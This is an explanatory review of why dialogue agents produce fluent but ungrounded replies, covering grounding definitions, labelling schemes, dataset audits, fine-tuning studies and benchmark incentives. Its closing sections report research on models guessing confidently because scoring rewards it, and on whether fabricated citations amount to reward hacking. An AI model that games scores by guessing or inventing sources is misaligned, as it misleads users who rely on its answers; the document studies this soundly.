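# Fluent but ungrounded responses from dialogue agents, how they are detected and how users judge them

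## What makes a response ungrounded?

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language, over one or more turns. Today's agents run on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, and their replies are nearly always grammatical, on topic and confident in tone. But some of what they assert has no support in the document they had to work from or in anything they learned from. Researchers usually call such statements hallucinations, a word that covers at least two different faults. A reply can stray from its source, meaning the text it should rest on (a supplied passage, a retrieved web page, a cited document), or it can be false. The two faults often occur together, but a reply can have one without the other, and whether people like the reply is a separate question.

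### How the text comes about

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which an example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and a word like "of" very little. The program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a likely next word is "Charles", followed by "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and a lot of text about Darwin.

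No step in this loop checks the sentence against a source, even when a developer puts a passage in front of the question. The passage becomes part of the text so far and shifts the probabilities, sometimes strongly, and usually toward words that agree with it.

Training doesn't supply the missing check either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that in pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict words, the data contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels for true and false. Models learn to spell because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can give the wrong date in a sentence just as well formed as one with the right date. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) conclude that because current models are fluent by default, nearly every output looks plausible,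 so plausibility doesn't distinguish one output from another.

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example. Someone who had never been to New York City asked to hear more about it, and the source text described the city's five boroughs and their merger in 1898. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, replied that the state of New York has over 46,000 large metropolitan areas and is the most populous in the country. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but none of its claims are in the source.

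### What it takes to be faithful

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, give a formal definition. Write $u_n$ for the reply at turn $n$ and $K_n$ for the source, taken as a collection of facts. The reply is faithful if and only if

$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq K_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \emptyset,\ \text{such that } \Gamma_n \vDash u_n.$$

A reply is grounded if some non-empty part of the source entails it (written $\vDash$). This means the reply is true in every possible situation where everything in that part is true. An ungrounded reply asserts at least one thing that doesn't follow from the source.

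This condition is strict because $u_n$ stands for the whole reply, so one unsupported detail makes the reply ungrounded. The phrase "non-empty part" adds less than it seems to, because whatever follows from one sentence of a source also follows from the whole source. It mainly serves to identify the evidence and to rule out cases where there is no source. Under classical entailment, two contradictory statements jointly entail everything, so any reply would count as grounded if the agent had retrieved two web pages that contradict each other, which is surely not what anyone wants. In practice, people label the replies by looking for the sentence that supports each one.

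(In conversation research "grounding" also means the process by which speakers establish mutual understanding, a sense that *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) takes from Clark and Brennan and that has nothing to do with support from a source.)

The FaithDial paper uses conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection in which one person, the wizard, sees a snippet of Wikipedia and uses it to talk with another, the seeker. In one conversation, the seeker would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard's snippet defines surfing as riding on the forward or deep face of a moving wave, which usually carries the surfer towards the shore. The wizard answers "I absolutely love to surf", adds that riding on the forward face of a moving wave is exhilarating, and asks whether there are many sharks nearby.

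By this definition, the wizard's stated love of surfing is ungrounded. The Wikipedia sentence doesn't entail it, since the sentence could be true even if the wizard had never surfed. The detail about the forward face of the wave does come from the snippet, so the reply is labeled a "partial hallucination".

Dziri and colleagues then hired workers to rewrite such replies. In the new version, the wizard says it can't surf because it is "just your virtual bot", says it is sorry about the sharks, and repeats the snippet's information about the two faces of the wave and the ride to the shore. Taken literally, the definition excludes this version too, because a sentence about wave riders doesn't entail that the speaker is a bot. Dziri and colleagues allow it under a separate rule: the wizard plays a bot, so it should acknowledge being one, and it should admit ignorance when the source has no answer.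 The definition doesn't apply to questions to the seeker, since a question is neither true nor false.

The next turn contains a smaller slip. According to the new snippet, surfable waves are found primarily in the ocean, but also in lakes and rivers. The original wizard mentions a hidden cove close to home and says the waves are found primarily in the *Pacific* ocean. The cove is easy to spot as an addition, but a reader in a hurry would probably miss "Pacific", which is one extra word in a sentence that otherwise follows Wikipedia closely.

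But the wizard in the original conversation was a human who may well love surfing and live near a cove. If so, those statements were true but still ungrounded.

### Support and truth come apart

In this invented example, a leaflet for a small harbour museum contains two facts: the museum opened in 1931, and entry is free on Sundays. The leaflet is a few years old, and the museum has since started charging on Sundays and added a rooftop café. An agent with only this leaflet as its source could give any of these replies.

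| Reply | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum opened in 1931." | Yes | Yes |
| "You can get in free on Sunday." | Yes | No, not any more |
| "There's a café on the roof." | No | Yes |
| "The museum has a whale skeleton." | No | No |

The Sunday reply is fully grounded, even though it will cost the visitor money. The café reply is true and useful but ungrounded. This matters because the visitor can't check it against the leaflet, and the agent came up with the café the same way it came up with the whale.

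A statement is factual if it is true in the world, whether or not the source contains it. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) measure factuality against knowledge of the world at a given time. The time matters for the Sunday reply, which used to be true. They also distinguish between evidence that supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. The leaflet contradicts "The museum opened in 1950" and leaves the statement about the café undetermined, so both statements are ungrounded.

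In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) turn the difference into two labelling rules. An answer $a$ consists of claims $c$, each a single checkable assertion, and $R$ denotes the reference answers. A label of 1 means "hallucination".

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \nvDash c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \vDash \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

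For a bare correct answer both labels are 0. For a wrong answer, or a right answer with a false detail attached, both are 1. They part when an answer is right and adds something true that the reference lacks: then $y_{\text{faith}}$ is 1 and $y_{\text{fact}}$ is 0. (The out-of-date leaflet hardly comes up in their setting, because their references are the answer keys of quiz datasets.)

This matters because answers often contain true details that the reference lacks. A person checked 900 answers from three small language models and judged 499 factually correct. The researchers then had other language models grade the same answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers when the prompt defined hallucination by support from the reference, but only 76 when the prompt asked about factual correctness. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the number fell only from 84 to 54, apparently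 because it applied the first prompt's definition less strictly. When the researchers removed elaborations from the answers, the share of correct answers flagged under the support-based prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that the extra details had caused the flags.

Those 381 flags are errors only if the aim was to find falsehoods. Many of them may be correct as judgements about whether the source supports the response. A quiz answer key is so short that it supports almost no added detail, whereas a full article would presumably support more.

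The word "hallucination" is ambiguous in the same way. Early research on text generation used it for output unfaithful to a source, as Kim and colleagues recount, and with large language models its meaning widened to false statements in general. Jurafsky and Martin define hallucinating as generating factually incorrect text, and OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, count anything that can't be fully verified from the source, "even if it is true in the real world", while Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve the word for confident errors. The café on the roof is a hallucination under Dziri and colleagues' definition but under none of the others, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret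 without knowing which fault the researchers counted.

### Two ways to label a reply

In dialogue research, people often apply these definitions using one of two schemes. One is BEGIN (Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded INteraction), which first appeared in the 2021 paper with the New York example. That version had three classes: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. The researchers also tried to divide the unattributable replies into unsupported, contradictory and off-topic ones, but gave up because the boundaries were too hard to draw. The five-class version comes from *On the Origin of Hallucinations*. It is shown below with invented replies to a visitor who has asked the museum's agent whether Sunday is a good day to come.

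| Class | Meaning | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The source supports everything in it | "Entry is free on Sundays." |
| Hallucination | The source can't verify it, true or not | "I went last Sunday and loved it." |
| Partial hallucination | The source supports part of it | "Entry is free on Sundays, and the café is open." |
| Generic | Vague, with no factual content | "I'm not sure about that." |
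| Uncooperative | The source supports it, but it misleads or doesn't fit the conversation | "The museum opened in 1931." |

The term "uncooperative" goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the principles that speakers follow when they cooperate in conversation. The class exists because an agent can give a response that its source supports just by copying the source. On closer inspection, most of the uncooperative replies from dialogue models did more or less this, reproducing large chunks of the passage regardless of what the other person had just asked.

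BEGIN puts generic replies in their own class so that automatic metrics don't penalise them like invented facts. A reply such as "I'm not sure about that" has no support in any source, but it misleads nobody, and BEGIN favours a model admitting ignorance over making something up.

The hallucination class is broader than the everyday idea of making things up. It includes personal opinions, feelings and experiences whenever the source doesn't contain them, so much harmless small talk counts as hallucination. People can still apply the scheme consistently. Two linguists who labelled Wizard of Wikipedia replies reached an agreement score of 0.89, and crowdworkers reached 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

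The other scheme is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021). Raters first see the conversation and the reply without the source, and decide whether they can understand all of the information in the reply. Rashkin and colleagues call such a reply interpretable, which here has nothing to do with looking inside a model. Raters see the source only if the reply is interpretable, and then decide whether the source fully supports it. To do this, they put "according to" and the source in front of the reply and judge whether the result is accurate.

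Their running example is a conversation about George Harrison. The user learns that Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968, and asks how old he was when it came out. The agent replies, "He was 25 years old." A rater can't check that sentence on its own, so they use the earlier turns to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out." The source doesn't state his age, but it gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release. The reply passes because his age can be calculated from those dates. If the agent had answered "the band was The Beatles", it would have failed at the first step, because nobody had mentioned a band.

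Hiding the source turned out to be crucial. People are used to working out what a speaker means, so when they can see the source, they can fill in what a confusing reply leaves out and then excuse the confusion.

AIS is looser than the formal definition of faithfulness in one respect, because it relies on what an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, rather than what is true in every possible situation. Suppose a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the reply is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the theatrical editions. Without those additions, strict entailment fails. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether the source supports the reply, which is partly why Rashkin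 and colleagues collected five judgements per reply.

Because of the two steps, an AIS score covers only the replies that raters could understand. For a small version of Google's T5 model with no training on the task, raters understood 43.0% of the replies and found 82.6% of those supported, so only about 36% of all its replies were both understood and supported.

Neither step checks whether a response is true, so the reply about free entry on Sundays would pass both. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth to separate measures, such as one for the quality of the source.

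## Did dialogue agents learn to invent from their training conversations?

Early dialogue agents did learn to invent from their training conversations to a large extent, though much of what they picked up was small talk rather than false information. Researchers usually built them by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained language model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case conversations between people who had a document in front of them. The model learns to predict what the people wrote, so if they often went beyond the document, it learns to do that too.

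*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri et al., 2022) uses the five BEGIN classes to measure how often people did this in three widely used collections of conversations.

### How people wrote the conversations

Paid crowdworkers wrote all three collections. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected 22,311 conversations for *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Before each reply, a search system showed the worker playing the wizard some passages from Wikipedia. The wizard clicked on a relevant sentence, or on "no sentence used", and then typed a reply. The researchers told wizards not to parrot the sentence and to make the knowledge fun and engaging if they could.

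*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) describes CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about 30 films. In about half of them, one worker had text from the film's Wikipedia article and tried to persuade the other to watch the film or to skip it. The worker with the text had strict instructions not to use outside knowledge. In the other half, both workers had the text and were told to discuss it and to show whether they liked the film, which they could only do with an ungrounded reply.

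For *Topical-Chat*, which dates from 2019, Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023) gave pairs of workers a mix of Wikipedia introductions, *Washington Post* articles and fun facts from Reddit, and asked them to chat for at least 20 turns. After each message, the worker recorded where its content came from, with "Personal Knowledge" as one of the options.

So workers who brought in their own lives and opinions were mostly doing their job.

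### What the audit counted

Two linguists labelled 200 random training replies from each collection. They found that 62.0% of the Wizard replies were wholly or partly ungrounded, as were 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in Topical-Chat. Most of the ungrounded Wizard replies also contained something from the passage. Only 19.7% of all Wizard replies had no supported content, compared with 61.4% in CMU-DoG.

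Four crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 Wizard replies and put the ungrounded share at 74.4%. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The crowdworkers may have been stricter or less careful, since they agreed with each other less than the linguists did. In the later FaithDial project, Dziri and colleagues found 71.4% of replies ungrounded and 20.9% faithful. They call this an audit of the entire collection but describe selecting only 5,649 conversations for the project, about a quarter of the total.

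These figures don't mean that most of the replies were false. The linguists also categorised what each reply was doing, and more than half of the ungrounded content in each dataset was disclosure, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experience (50.9% in the Wizard replies, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat). For example, one wizard who had a passage about time-travel stories said that their favourite version was in *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, which is ungrounded but hardly misinformation. Agreement on these categories was lower, at 0.78 for the linguists and 0.61 for the crowdworkers on the Wizard replies.

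Many other replies contained facts from outside the passage, and Dziri and colleagues didn't check whether those facts were true. For example, in a conversation about *The Social Network*, the worker's passage covered Mark Zuckerberg's breakup and an early website, and the worker correctly added that Justin Timberlake is in the film.

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) had already measured the Wizard data automatically in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. Of 73,571 training replies, 44% were in the first person, and a classifier predicted that 23% followed from the chosen sentence. The linguists' figure was higher, at 32.7%, including supported replies that didn't fit the conversation, but both estimates suggest that most replies didn't stick to the source.

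### What the models did with them

Dziri and colleagues tested three models trained on each collection. GPT-2 read the passage and the conversation as one continuous text, while DoHA, a model built on BART, processed them separately. CTRL was a version of GPT-2 that used extra tokens to steer it towards the source. The same two linguists labelled 200 replies from each model, with these results for Wizard of Wikipedia (generic replies make up most of the remainder):

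| Who wrote the reply | Fully ungrounded | Partly ungrounded | Total ungrounded | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-2's total was 19.2 points above the human total, and it was about 15 points above on the other two collections. The paper describes the 19.2 points as the rise in *fully* ungrounded replies, but that rise was much larger, from 19.7% to 66.0%. People tended to mix a fact from the passage with some chat, while GPT-2 often left out the fact. When GPT-2 was asked what it thought about cinematography, it replied that it was studying the subject and had been doing photography for over 15 years.

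Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the hallucinations in their training data. The evidence is good for GPT-2 but weaker for the other two models, because with 200 replies on each side, a gap of less than about nine points could easily be chance. DoHA was only 6.5 points above people on Wizard of Wikipedia and 6.0 on CMU-DoG, though it was 14.1 points above on Topical-Chat. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the human replies came from the training conversations, while the models answered different ones from the test set.

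CTRL is the odd one out. Rashkin and colleagues designed its method to make use of mixed training data without throwing any away. Before training, a program checks each human reply for three things: whether it uses the first person, how many of its words also appear in the source (high, medium or low), and whether a classifier predicts that the source entails it. The program then puts tokens recording the results in front of the model's input. During training, the model minimises

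$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, e, c),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the human reply, $x$ the conversation so far, $e$ the source passage and $c$ the control tokens. Without $c$, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With it, the model can learn that some tokens go with chatty replies and others with replies close to the source. In use, the developer always sets them to no first person, high overlap and entailed.

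This cut the ungrounded share to 36.0%, but 42.0% of the replies were now supported and uncooperative, mostly copied text. More than two-thirds of CTRL's supported replies didn't fit the conversation. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues' own version, someone said they had no sense of balance and found even riding a bike hard, and the model replied that "unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials". Rewarding word overlap predictably leads to copying, since the easiest way to share words with a passage is to repeat it.

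On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, CTRL's ungrounded share was about the same as people's (67.0% and 65.2%), which is still well below GPT-2's. Its inventions were also of a different kind. GPT-2 and DoHA mostly made up opinions and experiences, while CTRL, which had learned to avoid the first person, mostly added unsupported facts. For a user, that could well be worse. (Dziri and colleagues had to rebuild CTRL themselves, because its code wasn't public.)

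### Were the conversations the cause?

The audit measured how often people and models strayed from the source, but didn't test why. Dziri and colleagues suggest four reasons for the amplification and leave all of them to future work:

- In training, a model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own, so one slip can lead to another.
- The training objective makes the model assign probability to every reply in the data, including the bad ones.
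- Choosing tokens at random can produce an unsupported reply even when the model's most likely reply is supported.
- Pretraining on internet text may have left its own habits.

Rashkin and colleagues tested the conversations' role more directly in an appendix to their paper. They trained T5 on only the roughly 12,000 Wizard replies that avoided the first person, had high word overlap with the source and passed the entailment classifier. On familiar topics, the classifier then predicted that the source entailed 91.9% of the model's replies, compared with 45.1% when they trained T5 on all the replies. The test favors the filtered model, since the same classifier had helped choose its training replies, and that model also reused more of the source's words. But the gap is large and hard to explain unless the model learned most of its habits from the conversations.

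### Facts a model doesn't already know

Developers of today's assistants fine-tune much larger models on example responses to all sorts of requests, then train them further on people's preferences or on automatic checks of their answers. Often the model has no document to draw on and has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. A similar problem can still arise, because whoever writes an example response may know things that the model doesn't, just as the wizards knew things that weren't in the passage.

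In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions and PaLM 2, a Google model. They collected 170 answers to each question from the model before fine-tuning and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The questions had no source text to check answers against, so "hallucination" here means a wrong answer, particularly to a question the model could have got right before fine-tuning.

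PaLM 2 learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point where accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple linear formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

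$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. In the most extreme case, a model trained for 50 passes on only unknown facts correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had originally known best, down from 95.6% at the early stopping point. When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it.

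Gekhman and colleagues think that learning new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew because it learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) favour a different explanation, that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They taught Qwen 2.5, a small open model, that invented places were in particular countries. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the habit caused the damage, the two kinds should have been equally harmful. But after a million new facts, accuracy on known facts had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes.

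This is strong evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence about guessing, because the model could once answer all the test questions. A model could retain those facts and still learn to make up answers to unfamiliar questions.

The effect also looks smaller with realistic data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. When they penalised the model for output probabilities that differed from those of an earlier copy of itself, accuracy ended 1.7 points below the peak.

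In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to how assistants are used. They took 3,468 crowd-written requests and responses from the OpenAssistant collection, split each response into claims, and asked the small base model Qwen 3 4B several questions about each factual claim. The model could reliably recall about 79% of these claims. They then made three training sets with the same requests and the same number of refusals, but different shares of known facts in the responses. They tested each resulting model by asking for biographies of 500 people and checking the claims against Wikipedia.

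| Known facts in the training responses | Refusals | Share of claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Training only on known facts helped, but mostly by making the model more cautious. The share of supported claims excludes refusals, so it rises when a model declines to describe obscure people. The model also gave fewer correct facts in total. The harm didn't grow steadily with the share of unknown facts, unlike in Gekhman and colleagues' formula. Training on half unknown facts was about as bad as training on all unknown facts.

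All three training sets contained 302 refusals, yet one model refused 214 times and another only 4. A plausible explanation is that when every answer in the training data uses familiar facts, the model can learn to refuse unfamiliar questions. If the answers are full of unfamiliar facts too, unfamiliarity no longer signals when to refuse. This would be a learned habit of the kind Gekhman and colleagues had in mind, and it could exist alongside the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues found.

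Later training can again change the share of a model's claims that are supported. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the same biographies. After fine-tuning, 30.7% of its claims were supported and it refused 9 times. After further training on preferences and then on tasks with checkable answers, 51.8% were supported and it refused 229 times. On a broader set of topics, where it refused much less often, the supported share rose only from 77.9% to 78.5%.

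## Why do language models guess when they do not know?

A model can learn to guess from pretraining on ordinary text, without ever seeing a conversation, and later training often does not remove the habit. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

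Kalai wrote that 2025 paper with Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang to explain answers like these. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining makes errors on some facts almost unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward a guess over "I don't know". They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so their argument concerns whether statements are true, regardless of whether a source supports them.

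### From writing statements to sorting them

The first half compares generating a statement with deciding whether a given statement is valid. A language model can be used for the second task by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The theorem shows that a pretrained model that is bad at telling valid statements from invalid ones this way must also generate errors.

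Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible statements, made up of valid ones $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training data follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors at all, and the model gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. Its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to $\mathcal{E}$. For the sorting test, half the items come from $p$ and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model "accepts" a statement as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of items it gets wrong. Then

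$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The proof deals with the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with more than twice that probability, above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If the model rejects valid statements, those statements make up some share of the training data, and a calibrated model gives the same total probability to everything below the threshold. Each valid statement below the threshold gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they get at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and false statements get the rest of the total.

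The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the data that those statements make up. Pretraining should make $\delta$ small because, if the model gave these statements too much probability overall, training could improve its predictions by scaling all their probabilities down slightly.

An example with one person shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Only one date is right, so the model errs 364 times in 365, or 99.726% of the time. In the sorting test, each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date and gets the valid half of the test wrong, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$,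 or 99.725%.

The theorem assumes error-free data, and real data would probably lead to more errors. Its important assumption is that the model is calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but this is consistent with the theorem because the model's miscalibration, $\delta$, is very large. The result therefore applies to pretrained models and does not set a minimum error rate for finished assistants. A chart reprinted by OpenAI shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

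### Birthdays that appear once

To calculate an error rate, one needs to know how often the model faces a fact it can't work out. Kalai and Vempala introduced a way to estimate this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), and the later papers extend it to questions and abstention. The method applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where knowing some people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's.

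In training data with 100 million mentions of birthdays, 20 million might be the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The share of these one-off mentions, called the singleton rate in the papers, is then 20%. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates the chance that the next item drawn from the same distribution will be one that hasn't appeared before. So about a fifth of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen, and it will get nearly all of those wrong if it answers.

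The once-seen birthdays matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from the training data altogether. This doesn't mean that models get those birthdays wrong, since they may have memorised them.

The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 if all the questions are about birthdays). With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, this comes to $0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015$, or about 18%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand it is below zero and tells us nothing. Kalai and colleagues' own summary, that the model should get at least 20% wrong, is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. They also prove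 that a calibrated model could get close to that rate, with at most 20.1% errors in the 100-million case.

These rates apply if people ask about birthdays as often as the training data mentions them. If users mostly ask about celebrities, the real rate could be much lower.

The argument correctly predicts that models seldom get capital cities wrong, since the data repeats them constantly. It does less well with references to books and articles. Publications usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. Letter counting is another example of a poor fit between model and task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells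 the word out before answering, reliably gave the correct count of one.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to abstain. In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The second half of the argument is an attempt to explain why it hasn't.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has any chance of being right, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 and a fair answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

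Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is how confident the model should be before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, which is a slip.) The expected score is then $4q - 3$:

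| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a blind guess at a birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Abstains | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Guessing stops paying at 75%. Without the penalty it always pays, even for the birthday.

Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but a penalty of 0.09 points per error would reverse the order. At $t = 0.75$, both have negative scores (−0.46 for GPT-5-mini and −2.10 for o4-mini), so a program that always answered "I don't know" would score higher than either.

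When GPT-5-mini was told that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. It answered nearly every question, but only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so its earlier abstentions had mostly been sensible.

This is why Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the scoring rule. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 using a simple method of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, so a developer trying to climb a leaderboard wouldn't use it. When the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, the method raised every model's score.

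Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt explains only part of the improvement. When the penalty was 1 and the prompt didn't mention it, the cautious method already beat the ordinary one for all four models. Stating the penalty did make the models more careful on their own, and GPT-5's score without the cautious method rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, none of the four was careful enough to avoid a negative score without the method.

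Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be before it answers. A model could learn to follow a confidence rule stated in a test and still have to estimate how much a wrong answer would matter in a normal conversation.

### Do the tests cause the guessing?

The experiment shows which methods a developer would choose under each scoring rule, but it didn't involve training a model. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that scores influence which data, designs and models developers select, but they don't measure how much of today's guessing results from this influence.

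In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that their analysis names both a lack of knowledge and a bad incentive without separating them. He tried to separate them with 900 questions that asked for support from the literature in law, science and medicine. Some had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had no possible source. A model that makes up citations only because it can't recall the real ones should behave much the same on the obscure and impossible questions. If training has rewarded made-up citations, the model might behave differently on the two, because an honest answer to an impossible question differs from an honest answer to an obscure one.

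Naboulsi registered his predictions, then ran the questions on twelve versions of open models, from pretrained to fully trained. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before the later training stages and 56.7% after them. Asking for citations also raised the rate in the fully trained versions but not in the pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Contrary to his main prediction, later training didn't raise fabrication more in the cases expected to encourage it most, and adding three more models didn't change that result.

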